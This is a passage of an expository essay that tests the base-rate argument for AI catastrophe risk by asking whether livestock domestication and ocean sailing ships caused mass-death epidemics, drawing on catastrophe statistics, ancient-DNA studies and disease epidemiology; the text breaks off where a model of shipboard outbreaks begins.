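# Livestock diseases and ocean sailing as catastrophes of early technology, and their effect on base rates for AI risk

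## The argument from past technologies and the two disputed entries

People who make the base-rate argument from past technologies estimate the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) from history instead of from how AI systems work. They treat AI as the latest entry in a short list of general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity that spread through a whole economy and change it. Among the earlier entries they find none that killed a large part of humanity, and they conclude that AI probably won't either. Two of the older entries complicate this conclusion. One is the domestication of animals, from which some human infections may descend. The other is the three-masted sailing ship, which took Europeans and their infections to the Americas after 1492.

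Forecasters call the set of past cases to which they compare a new one a reference class. The frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate. If 3 of the last 60 launches of a rocket failed, the base rate of failure is 5%, and that is a sensible first guess for launch number 61. For AI the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. About two dozen general-purpose technologies came before it.
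3. None of them caused a catastrophe.
4. Without specific evidence that AI is different, a forecaster should expect it to turn out like the rest of its class.
5. So the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, before anyone looks at AI itself, is low.

The argument produces a prior, a starting probability that later evidence raises or lowers. Someone can accept every step and still think AI is dangerous because of the properties of AI systems, but they need more evidence if the prior is lower. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people, unless the text gives another threshold or adds a time limit.

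The estimate depends on a count of zero catastrophes caused by past technologies. That count ought to be checkable against the historical record, although whether AI resembles a steam engine is a matter of judgement.

### Which technologies are in the class

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" in the 1990s. The list of such technologies that people usually have in mind comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar on the technological revolutions of the last 10,000 years. They define a general-purpose technology as a single technology that is recognisable as the same one over its whole life. It starts with much room for improvement, comes into wide use with many uses, and has many spillover effects, which are changes in other technologies and activities.

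The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later spelled the definition out as six features in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The technology must develop together with a cluster of supporting inventions, make further inventions possible, and change society and politics through some of those further inventions. It must also have no close substitute, have a wide range of applications, and begin in a crude form. A critic had objected that the felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose" too. The economists reply that the pen fails the condition about substitutes, because a writer without one can use something else.

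The list, with rough dates, is as follows.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| 9000–7000 BC | Domestication of plants (9000–8000), domestication of animals (8500–7500), smelting of ore (8000–7000) |
| 4000–1200 BC | Wheel (4000–3000), writing (3400–3200), bronze (2800), iron (1200) |
| Early Middle Ages | Water wheel |
| 15th and 16th centuries | Three-masted sailing ship (15th), printing (16th) |
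| Late 18th century | Steam engine, factory system |
| Mid-19th century | Railway, iron steamship |
| Late 19th century | Internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Automobile, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

That makes 24, but copies of the list differ. Some include money and stop at biotechnology, which also makes 24. Others include both money and nanotechnology and add AI, for a total of 26. According to a footnote in an archived 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*, the table has more than 24 entries and the origin of the extra ones is unclear. The version without money is probably the original, since Bekar and his co-authors discuss nanotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology in their later paper, and money doesn't fit well with a definition based on inventions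 that start crude and improve. The differences matter little here because every version includes animals and ships.

The ship's place is also secure among scholars, though not beyond argument. In *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800* (2023), the maritime historian Richard Unger quotes the 2005 definition in full and traces the ship's spread as a textbook case. He notes that Lipsey and his co-authors found only two qualifying technologies from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, printing and the three-masted ship. Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who reviewed the book by Lipsey and his co-authors, was less sure about the boundary. He observed that ships are included and the screw is not, although nearly every machine has screws in it, while a ship only moves things from one place to another.

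Bekar and his colleagues answer this objection with two definitions. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses. The broader one, which they prefer, also includes a technology with a single generic use if most of the economy relies on it. A forecaster could adopt the narrower definition to drop the ship from the reference class, but would then also have to drop printing, the railway, the automobile and the airplane, which qualify only under the broader one. The class would be much smaller, and the absence of catastrophes across fewer cases is weaker evidence.

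The list of 24 could also grow. Bekar and colleagues identify general-purpose technologies by six features and count lasers as one, though lasers are not among the 24. The agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan's separate list of six technologies that owed much to military spending includes nuclear energy and the space industries, which are also missing from the 24. So "about two dozen" fairly describes one well-known list, but it is not a complete count.

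If scholars chose which technologies to call general-purpose by their good effects, a list free of disasters would tell a forecaster very little. Bekar and his co-authors guard against something like this by defining the class by features of the technologies themselves and treating effects on the wider economy as a separate question. Lasers are their example of a technology that qualifies without having disrupted much. But Unger regards generating economic growth as one of the main features, if not the main one, that distinguish these technologies. Historians compile these lists when looking for the causes of growth, and nobody seems to have compiled one to explain mass death.

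### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) is the most careful attempt to put numbers on the historical side of the argument. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how often events kill a large share of the world's people and what kinds of events do it. He started from deaths and worked back to causes, rather than mainly counting technologies, so his data are a useful check on the claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe.

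He used Wikipedia lists of major wars, slavery and other forced labour, famines, epidemics, and natural disasters. He wrote a script to collect the entries and divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. He also checked lists of technological disasters but excluded them because their death tolls were much smaller. He left out genocides because they were often part of wars already on the list, so some deaths would have been counted twice.

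Steinhardt then applied two thresholds. The looser one takes in any event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, however long it lasted. That gives 85 events, 80 of them since the year 0: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The stricter one requires at least 1% of humanity to have died within less than a decade, and 17 events meet it. (Two prehistoric episodes stay outside the count, among them the Toba eruption of roughly 75,000 years ago.)

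Older records are thin, so he calculated his rates from events since 1500. He found 51 over the looser threshold, or 0.11 a year, and 11 over the stricter one, or about 0.02 a year. Events that quickly kill 1% of the world's people have therefore happened about twice a century.

For a toll of 10% he had to extrapolate. Among fast events that killed at least 1%, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, a pattern that statisticians call Zipf's law. An event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common:

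rate at 10% ≈ rate at 1% × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year

That is 0.2% a year, or once in five centuries, and about 5% over 25 years. The pattern does not hold for smaller disasters. Zipf's law predicts 0.2 events a year at the 0.1% level, but Steinhardt found 0.08, perhaps because chroniclers missed some of them.

The 10% figure deserves some caution because none of his 11 strict events since 1500 came close to 10%. The worst was the Second World War, at 3.1%. Only two events in the dataset of fast catastrophes passed 10%, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, and both are medieval or earlier. Two events in roughly two thousand years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half the extrapolated rate. With so few cases, the two rates don't really conflict, but a single extra event in the modern period would matter a great deal.

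Steinhardt acknowledges that many of the historical death tolls are guesswork and that the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice in the set of 85, as a war and as a famine. He attributes the apparent surge in catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 to better record-keeping. Two statistical tests gave him no reason to think that the rate varied from decade to decade in the four centuries before 1900. Catastrophes have been less frequent since about 1950. He counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second.

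All 17 strict events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt also looked at a second reference class, the extinction of other species, and from the two together he drew up a list of what drives catastrophes:

- natural events on a regional or global scale, such as famines, climate shifts and natural disasters;
- new, highly adapted organisms that copy themselves, such as pathogens, predators and invasive species, above all where the victims have had no chance to adapt to them;
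- coordinated groups of people in search of resources, land or power.

He explains the list by arguing that a cause of worldwide harm must either start out large or have a way to grow, such as self-replication or coordination. He also stresses that the causes add to one another. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death reached them, for example, and shifts in climate may have driven the rodents that carried it.

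Steinhardt writes that many technologies have appeared over the course of history and "none has caused a catastrophe in the sense defined above." He infers that the mere arrival of a new technology can't push the risk far above its usual level, and later in the post he writes that this record should lower the prior on AI. He is still worried, because he thinks AI's resemblance to epidemics and organised groups outweighs its resemblance to other technologies. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in large groups, and he thinks almost no earlier technology had that combination. He expects AI to add a further 10% to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people over 25 years.

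### The two Mexican epidemics

The full table of strict events is in a draft of the same work, which Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, put together before publication. The prose of both versions gives the 17 events as five wars, eight famines and four epidemics. The table in the draft has four wars and five epidemics. The epidemics are these:

| Epidemic | Years | Deaths | Share of world population |
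|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Smallpox epidemic, Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |

Two of the five, a smallpox epidemic and an outbreak of cocoliztli, struck Mexico within sixty years of Columbus's first voyage. The smallpox arrived during the Spanish conquest. Cocoliztli is the Nahuatl name for a deadly fever whose cause is still uncertain. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An illustrated history of the world's deadliest epidemics* (2023) includes both among the epidemics known to have killed more than a million people, along with another cocoliztli outbreak in 1576. This is only mild corroboration, because the labels in the two lists match almost word for word and the lists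 may well share a source.

Steinhardt states that no technology has caused a catastrophe, but at the 1% threshold his study also includes two epidemics that followed the arrival of European ships. He doesn't discuss whether the ships played a role, and his method gave him little reason to. He assigns each event a single type based on the immediate cause of death, such as war, famine or epidemic, so an epidemic that reached its victims by sea is recorded only as an epidemic. Technology could enter the count only through disasters in which a machine or a factory killed people directly, and those were too small, so the count of zero is partly a result of how he classified the events.

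Steinhardt treats the extinctions of other species differently. He counts the dogs and rats that people brought to new lands as one of the ways humans drove animals extinct, even though the people did not kill those animals themselves. By the same reasoning, a ship that brings smallpox to a port has some share in the outbreak. Steinhardt does allow for indirect roles at one point, where he writes that technology doesn't seem to be a "direct culprit" in most human catastrophes, which is a much weaker claim than "none has caused".

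The time limit also matters. Neither Mexican epidemic killed close to 10% of humanity, so the count at that threshold stays at zero if each outbreak is counted separately. But both were part of the collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas over the century or so after 1492, which historians sometimes call the Great Dying. A rule that admits only events shorter than a decade splits this collapse into separate events and counts only the two largest. Steinhardt's working notes, at the end of his draft, include an entry for the whole European colonisation of the Americas from 1492 to 1691, with 26 million deaths, or 5.2% of the world's population in 1492. One table in the notes labels it a war, while another lists the cause as disease, which killed more people than fighting did, according to the published post.

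On that figure, even the whole collapse falls short of 10%, but the figure is uncertain. Our World in Data's *Historical pandemics* explains that researchers estimate the toll of an event like this by comparing the population before and after. Nobody took a census of the Americas in 1491, so the starting population is also an estimate. A higher starting population means a higher toll, and some estimates would put the toll above 10%.

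### From herds to ships

The biology of infection links the two disputed entries. A zoonosis is an infection that passes from animals to people. Rabies is a familiar example, and people who catch it almost never pass it on. Occasionally an animal infection adapts to people so well that it spreads between them and no longer needs the animal, and some of the great human diseases probably began this way. A crowd disease is an acute infection, such as measles or smallpox, that persists only in large, connected populations. Each patient is infectious for a few weeks at most, then dies or recovers with lasting immunity. The infection therefore soon runs out of people to infect in a village and disappears, while a large population has enough births and newcomers to keep it going year after year.

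The two entries may form a causal chain. Farmers in Europe, Asia and Africa lived close to their herds for thousands of years, and some of the animals' infections spread to people. Farming also fed the dense populations in which crowd diseases could persist. The peoples of the Americas kept few herd animals and had no exposure to smallpox or measles, so almost nobody there was immune when three-masted ships brought these diseases across the Atlantic. On this account, the worst result of keeping livestock came some nine thousand years after the practice began.

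Economists who study general-purpose technologies accept long causal chains of this kind when the outcome is good. Bekar and colleagues credit the three-masted ship with the first truly global trade and the rise of joint-stock companies and marine insurance. They also credit it with contributing to the science of magnetism, because navigators wanted to know why compass needles behaved strangely in mid-Atlantic. They say the ship also made European colonisation of the Americas possible. Anyone who attributes all of these effects to the ship needs a reason to leave out the epidemics that came with colonisation. Two possible reasons are that the sailors did not build their ships to spread smallpox and that conquest, forced labour and hunger also killed people.

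At first sight, the case for changing the count is stronger for ships than for animals, because the voyages are documented, while the animal origins of the diseases are inferred from biology. The case also depends on how many people died, what killed them, and how much of the result should be attributed to the technology. A forecaster who uses the existing list of two dozen technologies, which includes both animals and ships, has to decide whether the number of catastrophes among them is still zero, or is one or two.

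## How far domesticated animals gave rise to crowd diseases

Domesticated animals can be blamed for a catastrophe only if the diseases that killed people on a large scale came from herds or would not have existed without them. Biologists have been checking this one pathogen at a time. So far, the evidence for a livestock origin is good for measles and unclear for most other diseases, while tuberculosis probably did not come from livestock. Popular histories nevertheless often treat the livestock origin of these diseases as settled.

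Even an infection that came from livestock needed a large human population to become a crowd disease, and crops supplied most of the food for such populations.

### Why measles needs so many people

An infection's critical community size is the smallest population in which it can persist without being reintroduced from outside. For measles it is roughly 250,000 to 500,000 people, as Clark and Sinn note in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (2026). Researchers estimate such figures by comparing isolated populations of different sizes to see where the disease persists. In *Origins of major human infectious diseases*, Wolfe, Dunavan and Diamond (2007) put the minimum at several hundred thousand for rubella and whooping cough too.

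The number is so large because measles lasts only about two weeks and nobody catches it twice. The virus needs at least 26 new people to infect each year, and in an isolated place only births supply them steadily. At 35 births a year for every 1,000 inhabitants, a plausible rate before modern medicine, a village of 750 people has about 26 babies a year. That would be just enough if each patient infected exactly one other person, but measles spreads much faster. According to Clark and Sinn, a person without immunity has a 90% chance of infection when exposed, so the virus infects every susceptible child in the village within weeks and then dies out.

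In a larger population nearly every child still catches measles sooner or later, so the number of cases in a year is close to the number of births. That gives a rough estimate of how many people have the infection at any one time:

people infected at once ≈ births per year × length of infection in years

A city of 300,000 has about 10,500 births a year. If nearly everyone catches measles once and a case lasts two weeks, about 400 people have it at once on average. But cases come in waves, and the number falls far below the average between them. If it falls to 2% of the average, the city still has eight patients, and the chain of infection probably survives. In a town of 10,000, the average is about 13, and 2% of that is less than one person, so the chain probably breaks. The birth rate and the 2% are only illustrative, but any realistic values lead to the same problem for small towns.

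No population of this size existed before farming. Wolfe and colleagues date the start of the steep rise in human numbers to around 11,000 years ago and infer that the crowd diseases must have evolved since then. They classify 10 of the 15 most important diseases of temperate regions as crowd diseases, but none of the 10 most important tropical diseases.

Hunter-gatherers had their own infections, of kinds that can survive in small groups. Yellow fever also lives in wild animals. Malaria leaves only partial immunity, so the same person can catch it again. Chagas' disease, a parasitic infection, lasts for years, which gives each patient a long time to pass it on. Hepatitis B can also be a slow infection, and geneticists have recovered its virus from hunter-gatherers who lived in America and Europe around 10,000 BCE, according to *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (2025).

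### From animal infection to human disease

Wolfe and colleagues divide the path from an animal infection to a purely human one into five stages.

| Stage | Who carries the pathogen and how it spreads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animals only; no known natural infections in people | Most malaria parasites |
| 2 | People catch it from animals but do not pass it on | Rabies, anthrax, West Nile virus |
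| 3 | People pass it on a few times, then the outbreak dies out | Ebola, monkeypox |
| 4 | Animals still carry it, but people also pass it on in long chains | Yellow fever, dengue, influenza A, cholera |
| 5 | People only | Measles, mumps, smallpox, syphilis |

A pathogen can stay at any of these stages indefinitely. Rabies has remained at stage 2 because it spreads among animals by biting, and people seldom bite each other. Ebola passes between people but has not yet done so for long. Nearly half of the 25 diseases that Wolfe and colleagues studied have not reached stage 5, although all 25 are or were among the worst human diseases.

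The chance that an animal infection reaches people depends on how common the animal is, how many are infected, how often people come into contact with them and how easily the pathogen passes at each contact. The chance is also higher for animals closely related to humans. AIDS came from chimpanzees, which are close relatives, although they are rare and few people meet them. Rodents are much more distant relatives, but they are numerous and live in people's houses. Cattle, pigs and sheep are numerous too, and farmers handle them every day. Herds can also pick up infections from wild animals and bring them closer to people.

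Livestock therefore seem a likely source, and Wolfe and colleagues conclude that 8 of the 15 temperate diseases "probably or possibly" came from domestic animals: diphtheria, influenza A, measles, mumps, pertussis, rotavirus, smallpox and tuberculosis. They trace hepatitis B to apes, and plague and typhus to rodents. They could not identify a source for rubella, syphilis, tetanus or typhoid. They attribute at most three of the ten tropical diseases to domestic animals, and possibly none.

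The word "possibly" reflects a lot of uncertainty. In 2006, the biologist Jessica Pearce-Duvet reviewed the evidence on several diseases commonly traced to livestock. She found the case strongest for measles and pertussis and unclear for most of the others. Genetic work since then has strengthened the case for measles and weakened it for some of the other diseases.

### Measles and the cattle plague

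The closest known relative of the measles virus is the rinderpest virus, which caused a devastating cattle disease until veterinarians eradicated it. The next closest infects sheep and goats. Because both relatives infect grazing animals, most biologists think measles began as a cattle virus. However, Düx, Lequime and colleagues point out in *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE* (2020) that nobody has formally established the direction of the jump between cattle and humans.

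To estimate when two viruses split, biologists count the differences between their genomes and divide by the rate at which such differences build up. This method, called a molecular clock, has given very different dates for the split between measles and rinderpest. *Origin of measles virus* (Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani, 2010) dated it to the 11th or 12th century, while *Molecular evolution of haemagglutinin (H) gene in measles virus* (Kimura, Saitoh and colleagues, 2015) dated it to about 1760. Both dates are hard to reconcile with the Persian physician Rhazes's description of measles in the 10th century.

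These clocks probably ran too fast. Over a few decades, a virus carries many slightly harmful mutations that natural selection later removes. Some positions in the genome also change more than once, and the later change hides the earlier one. Applying a rate measured over decades to a split that happened many centuries ago therefore makes the split look too recent.

Düx and colleagues dealt with this partly by finding an older virus. In a Berlin museum, they found the preserved lung of a patient who had died of measles-related pneumonia in 1912, and they recovered about 96% of the virus's genome from it. The oldest measles genome until then was from 1954. They compared the 1912 genome with those of other measles viruses, rinderpest and the sheep and goat virus, 51 genomes in all, using a series of models that let the clock run at different speeds in different periods and branches. More realistic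 models gave older dates for the split. The best model dated it to 528 BCE, with a plausible range from 1174 BCE to 165 CE. As a check, they also used the models to estimate the age of the 1912 virus. The best model's estimate was 1929, with a range that included the true date.

The split gives only the earliest possible date for human measles. The virus could have reached people at any time between then and the late 19th century, when the last common ancestor of all known human strains lived, although Rhazes's description makes a very late date unlikely. Düx and colleagues favour an early jump because several cities in North Africa, India, China, Europe and the Near East passed the critical community size around 300 BCE. In their scenario, a cattle virus repeatedly infected people but died out each time because there were too few of them, until cities grew large enough to sustain it. They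 call this a working hypothesis. The split also matches the growth of cities only loosely, because its estimated date range covers more than 1,300 years.

Whichever of these dates is right, people had kept cattle for about 7,000 years before measles appeared. Living with cattle was probably necessary for measles to emerge, but for most of that time it was not enough.

### Diseases with weaker links to livestock

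Smallpox was the most important disease in the American epidemics, and its origin is among the least certain. Wolfe and colleagues name camelpox as its closest known relative, but they don't know whether camelpox is really a camel virus or a rodent virus that also infects camels. Biologists think the poxviruses of domestic mammals evolved from those of African rodents, and when Wolfe and colleagues wrote, nobody had surveyed rodents well enough to rule out a closer relative of smallpox among them. People may have caught the ancestor of smallpox from a camel, a rodent, or another animal that a rodent had infected.

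Smallpox also seems to be thousands of years younger than farming. Tournier (2020), in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought*, objected to an article that presented measles, smallpox and tuberculosis as results of the agricultural revolution 12,000 years ago. He thinks the measles and smallpox viruses probably emerged much later. *Variola virus genome sequenced from an eighteenth-century museum specimen* (Ferrari, Neukamm and colleagues, 2020) also supports a recent origin of smallpox. A late date doesn't rule out an origin in livestock, since measles was late too, but it makes smallpox harder to treat as a direct result of domestication.

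Tuberculosis may be an old human infection that spread to cattle and other grazing animals. Biologists used to think that people caught it from cattle, but by 2007, as Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge, the reverse had become the more popular view. Tournier likewise says that people carried tuberculosis before they farmed. The infection can remain inactive in the body for decades, so it can persist in small populations.

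In Pearce-Duvet's review, the evidence for an origin in domesticated animals is stronger for pertussis. Ancient DNA is a poor way to test this, because geneticists mostly sample teeth and bones, while the bacterium lives in the airways and rarely enters the blood that would carry it there. The origin of mumps is even harder to trace. Its closest known relatives infect pigs and bats, and Wolfe and colleagues can't tell whether pigs infected people, people infected pigs, or bats infected both.

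Domestic animals probably contributed to influenza A more as carriers than as its original source. Its natural hosts are wild birds, and Wolfe and colleagues use it as their example of an infection that passes from wild animals through domestic herds to people. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* (Runge, Light-Maka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 1918 pandemic probably began with a bird virus too. The birds may not have been poultry, so even here the farm's role is uncertain.

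*Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid, may have caused cocoliztli, the fever that killed millions in Mexico. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* (2021) reports that geneticists have found it in a 13th-century skeleton from Norway and in human remains from a 16th-century site in Mexico. The bacterium was therefore in Europe well before the Spanish conquest. Some of its close relatives infect pigs, so a livestock connection is plausible, but that does not establish how people first caught it.

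### Sikora and colleagues' survey of ancient DNA

In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) tested whether infections from animals became more common as herding spread. They used DNA data from the remains of 1,313 people who lived in Eurasia over a span of 37,000 years, about three-quarters of them in its western part. Other researchers had sequenced the remains to study human ancestry, but teeth and bones also contain DNA from microbes in the blood, the mouth and the surrounding soil. Sikora and colleagues matched these microbial fragments to known species and kept only those with the chemical damage typical of old DNA.

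The researchers obtained 5,486 matches, 3,384 of them to species that can cause disease in people. They grouped the species by usual host and found microbes of the mouth and soil in every period. Species that people catch from animals first appeared about 6,500 years ago, became more common from about 6,000 years ago, and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when herders from the grasslands north of the Black Sea were migrating into Europe. The paper describes this as direct evidence that the change in lifestyle brought more infectious disease. In the University of Cambridge press release, team leader Eske Willerslev said that "DNA shows us that it happened at least 6,500 years ago".

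The study is good evidence that infections from animals were widespread by the time herding was. It is weaker evidence that they began 6,500 years ago, because people had domesticated animals at least 3,000 years earlier and infections in between could have gone undetected. Runge and colleagues cite an 8,000-year-old genome of *Brucella melitensis* from a sheep. This bacterium causes brucellosis, one of the livestock infections that Sikora and colleagues could not reliably identify in their human samples. Sikora and colleagues also think that people caught infections from animals before the earliest cases in their data.

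Animal infections can also come from species other than livestock, as plague does from rodents. One of the earliest in the study was *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a gut bacterium that people catch from undercooked meat. It came from a hunter-gatherer who lived in Denmark about 6,400 years ago and could have caught it from boar or deer, which carry it as well as cattle and sheep. The study also found one form of leptospirosis, a bacterial fever, in Sweden from more than 5,400 years ago. This form now occurs mainly in cattle, so it is more likely to have been a farm infection.

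The survey has very little evidence on the crowd diseases themselves. Measles, mumps, rubella and influenza are missing from the data because they are RNA viruses, and RNA decays much faster than DNA. Tuberculosis is missing because most patients have too little of the bacterium in their blood. Smallpox is a DNA virus, but the survey found only one probable case, in a Viking Age Norwegian who also had leprosy. Its authors argue that the timing should hold for RNA viruses too, because the same conditions help them pass from animals to people. That is reasonable for the first jump to people, but a virus like measles could not persist in people until populations were large enough.

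By contrast, infections that live mainly in people were already present before they became more common about 2,500 years ago, close to when Düx and colleagues think cities became large enough for measles. These infections are mostly bacterial, and the match in timing could be a coincidence, but growing towns explain the rise more naturally than the arrival of livestock several thousand years before.

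The survey also weakens the case for a livestock origin for one of the eight diseases on Wolfe and colleagues' list. Sikora and colleagues report a probable diphtheria infection in a hunter-gatherer who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago, before herd animals are usually thought to have been domesticated. If the identification is right, diphtheria did not depend on farming to start infecting people.

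### Plague and the sheep from Arkaim

The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, caused the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, the only two fast catastrophes in Steinhardt's data that killed more than 10% of humanity. It lives in wild rodents, but recent discoveries suggest that livestock helped bring an early form of it to people.

Sikora and colleagues found 42 probable cases of plague, the oldest between about 5,700 and 5,300 years old, at sites from western Russia to Lake Baikal in Siberia. This early plague mostly lacked *ymt*, a gene that helps the bacterium survive in a flea's gut. Spyrou, Tukhbatova and colleagues argue in *Analysis of 3800-year-old Yersinia pestis genomes suggests Bronze Age origin* (2018) that bubonic plague, the later form spread by fleas, may have begun in the Bronze Age. It is unclear how the earlier strains reached people over such a large area without efficient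 transmission by fleas.

Domesticated sheep may have passed an early form of plague to people. *Pathogen discovered in 4,000-year-old sheep tooth* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that researchers found the bacterium in a 4,000-year-old domesticated sheep from Arkaim, a herding settlement in the Russian steppe. The sheep is the early plague's first known animal host, and its bacterium was almost identical to one from a person who had lived nearby at about the same time. The team thinks that sheep grazing over large pastures came into contact with infected wild animals, perhaps through carcasses, and that people caught plague while butchering the sheep or eating undercooked meat. Sheep still cause small outbreaks in this way where plague persists.

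Plague probably persisted in some unidentified wild animal, and herding gave people more chances to catch it. Livestock would then have passed the infection from the wild animal to people. The researchers don't think sheep carried plague across the continent, because nearly identical strains from the same period have been found thousands of kilometres apart, too far for sick sheep or sick people to have travelled.

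Researchers disagree about how far this early plague spread between people. According to the sheep genome study, the known infections in humans and sheep were probably isolated jumps from the wild host. Sikora and colleagues think local epidemics were more likely than others had assumed, because they found several victims in the same burial places. Both could be right if the bacterium caused brief outbreaks after each jump.

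Herding might be linked to a catastrophe long before the voyages to America, if it caused large epidemics. *Yersinia pestis genomes reveal plague in Britain 4000 years ago* (2023) reports that plague had reached Britain by then, and that some researchers have proposed it contributed to the decline of certain farming societies in Late Neolithic Europe. Sikora and colleagues suggest that waves of infections from animals may have reduced Europe's population about 5,000 years ago and made room for the steppe herders, much as happened later in the Americas. This is still speculation, because the DNA shows that people had plague when they died, but a few dozen infections are too few to estimate how many people died across the continent.

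More animal remains would help settle some of these questions, but they are hard to use. Runge and colleagues tested 346 bones and teeth from 34 sites in Europe and Central Asia, mostly from livestock, and chose many of them because they showed signs of disease. They identified 29 kinds of bacteria that can cause illness, but no viruses or parasites. People slaughtered most farm animals, often while the animals were healthy, and cooking damaged the DNA. People also threw the bones away instead of burying them. Failing to find a crowd disease in an ancient herd is therefore only weak evidence that the herd never had it.

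### Whether farmers died at higher rates than foragers

Farming could have shortened lives even without a single great epidemic. Researchers have long suspected that deaths from infection rose when people settled down, an idea called the first epidemiological transition. Sikora and colleagues write that direct evidence for it is scarce and that it is still disputed. Their own results show how often infections appear in remains, not how often people died of them.

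Farming populations could grow even if farmers were dying faster, because growth depends on births as well as deaths. The growth was also very slow. Steinhardt's figures for the Black Death imply a world population of about 450 million in the 1340s. A common rough estimate is that about 5 million people were alive when farming began some 10,000 years earlier. On those figures, the population multiplied by 90, which is an average growth rate of only about 0.045% a year, or 0.45 more births than deaths per 1,000 people.

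Suppose that foragers had 30 births and 30 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and farmers had 40 births and 39.55 deaths. The farmers would have grown in number at the observed rate even though their death rate was almost a third higher. Their life expectancy at birth would have been about 25 years, compared with about 33 for the foragers, since life expectancy is roughly 1 divided by the death rate in a population that barely grows. These invented numbers show that population growth doesn't rule out a large rise in mortality. Growth isn't evidence for such a rise either, since farmers with the same birth rate as foragers and a lower death rate would also have grown in number.

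Whether early farmers died at higher rates than foragers is still an open question, and it is hard to settle from skeletons. Many fatal infections leave no mark on bone, and when birth rates rise, a cemetery contains more children even if each child's chance of dying stays the same. Sikora and colleagues note that until about 1850, at least a quarter of children died before their first birthday and about another quarter before they were 15, with infections causing more than half of these deaths. To know how many of these deaths farming added, researchers would need comparable figures for foragers.

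### Separating animals, crops and crowding

The standard list of general-purpose technologies has separate entries for plant and animal domestication. To attribute crowd diseases to one of them, a forecaster has to separate their effects, which can be done roughly by comparing two regions of the world.

Before 1492 the Americas had productive crops and large cities but few herd animals. Wolfe and colleagues count 14 major species of livestock, 13 of them from Europe, Asia or Africa. The exception was the llama. People did not milk it or keep it indoors, and it has not passed any known disease to humans. Of the 25 major human diseases they studied, 18 certainly or probably began in the Old World, and only Chagas' disease clearly began in the Americas. This suggests that crops and cities without livestock produce few crowd diseases.

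The Americas also differed in other ways. People had lived there for only about 14,000 years, and American monkeys are less closely related to humans than African apes are. Wolfe and colleagues use these facts to explain why the Americas had few tropical diseases. For the temperate diseases they point to livestock, but that argument depends on the animal origins they assign to those diseases, and several of those origins now look doubtful.

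The Eurasian steppe was the reverse case, with many animals and few large settlements. Its herders had plague and other infections, and Sikora and colleagues found some of their highest infection rates there. But a measles-like virus that reached the herders from cattle would have died out quickly because there were too few people to sustain it.

Measles is the best example of a crowd disease that came from domesticated animals, and even measles needed crowds as well as cattle. Livestock also gave people brucellosis and some leptospirosis, helped plague to reach them, and may have brought influenza from wild birds. Crops fed most of the people in the cities, and stored grain attracted rats and their fleas, so later plague was at least as much a consequence of crops as of herding. Crowding isn't on the list of technologies, but cities grew out of many that are, from the wheel to writing. Düx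 and colleagues attribute the growth of very large cities to both economic and political changes.

None of the five epidemics in Steinhardt's draft table has a firm livestock origin, which is a problem for the theory that livestock caused the deadliest epidemic diseases. Two were plague, which came from rodents. The 1918 influenza probably came from birds, perhaps without passing through a farm. Nobody is sure what caused cocoliztli, and the ancestor of smallpox may have lived in a rodent. Measles probably did come from livestock, but it isn't in the table. It killed many people in the Americas, so livestock probably contributed to the deaths there, but the case for adding livestock diseases to the count of technological catastrophes is much weaker if it depends on smallpox.

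## How sailing ships carried infections across oceans

Whatever their origins, smallpox and measles had to survive several weeks at sea to reach the Americas. A crowd disease can run out of people to infect on a ship, as it can in a village, and die out before the ship lands.

Sheldon Dudley, a Royal Navy surgeon who studied the influenza of 1918, reported that outbreaks on ships lasted between ten days and three weeks, while a wave ashore lasted about three months (quoted in Blackmore, 2023, *Rethinking the Columbian Exchange*). He attributed the shorter outbreaks to crowding. The hooks for sailors' hammocks were less than two feet apart, so the infection spread quickly to everyone who could catch it.

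Older histories paid little attention to how ships carried infections across oceans. In 1962 the historian Woodrow Borah wrote that the Americas and the Pacific received the full range of Old World diseases within a few decades of contact. Alfred Crosby and other environmental historians of the 1970s thought the first arrivals were spread over one or two centuries. *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam* (Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith, 2024) used a mathematical model to estimate how often an infection would outlast a voyage, given the ship, the disease and the people on board.

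### The model of an outbreak at sea

Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith sort the people on a ship into four groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Exposed people have caught it but can't yet pass it on. Infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. Epidemiologists call this an SEIR model, after the initials. A simulated voyage runs as follows:

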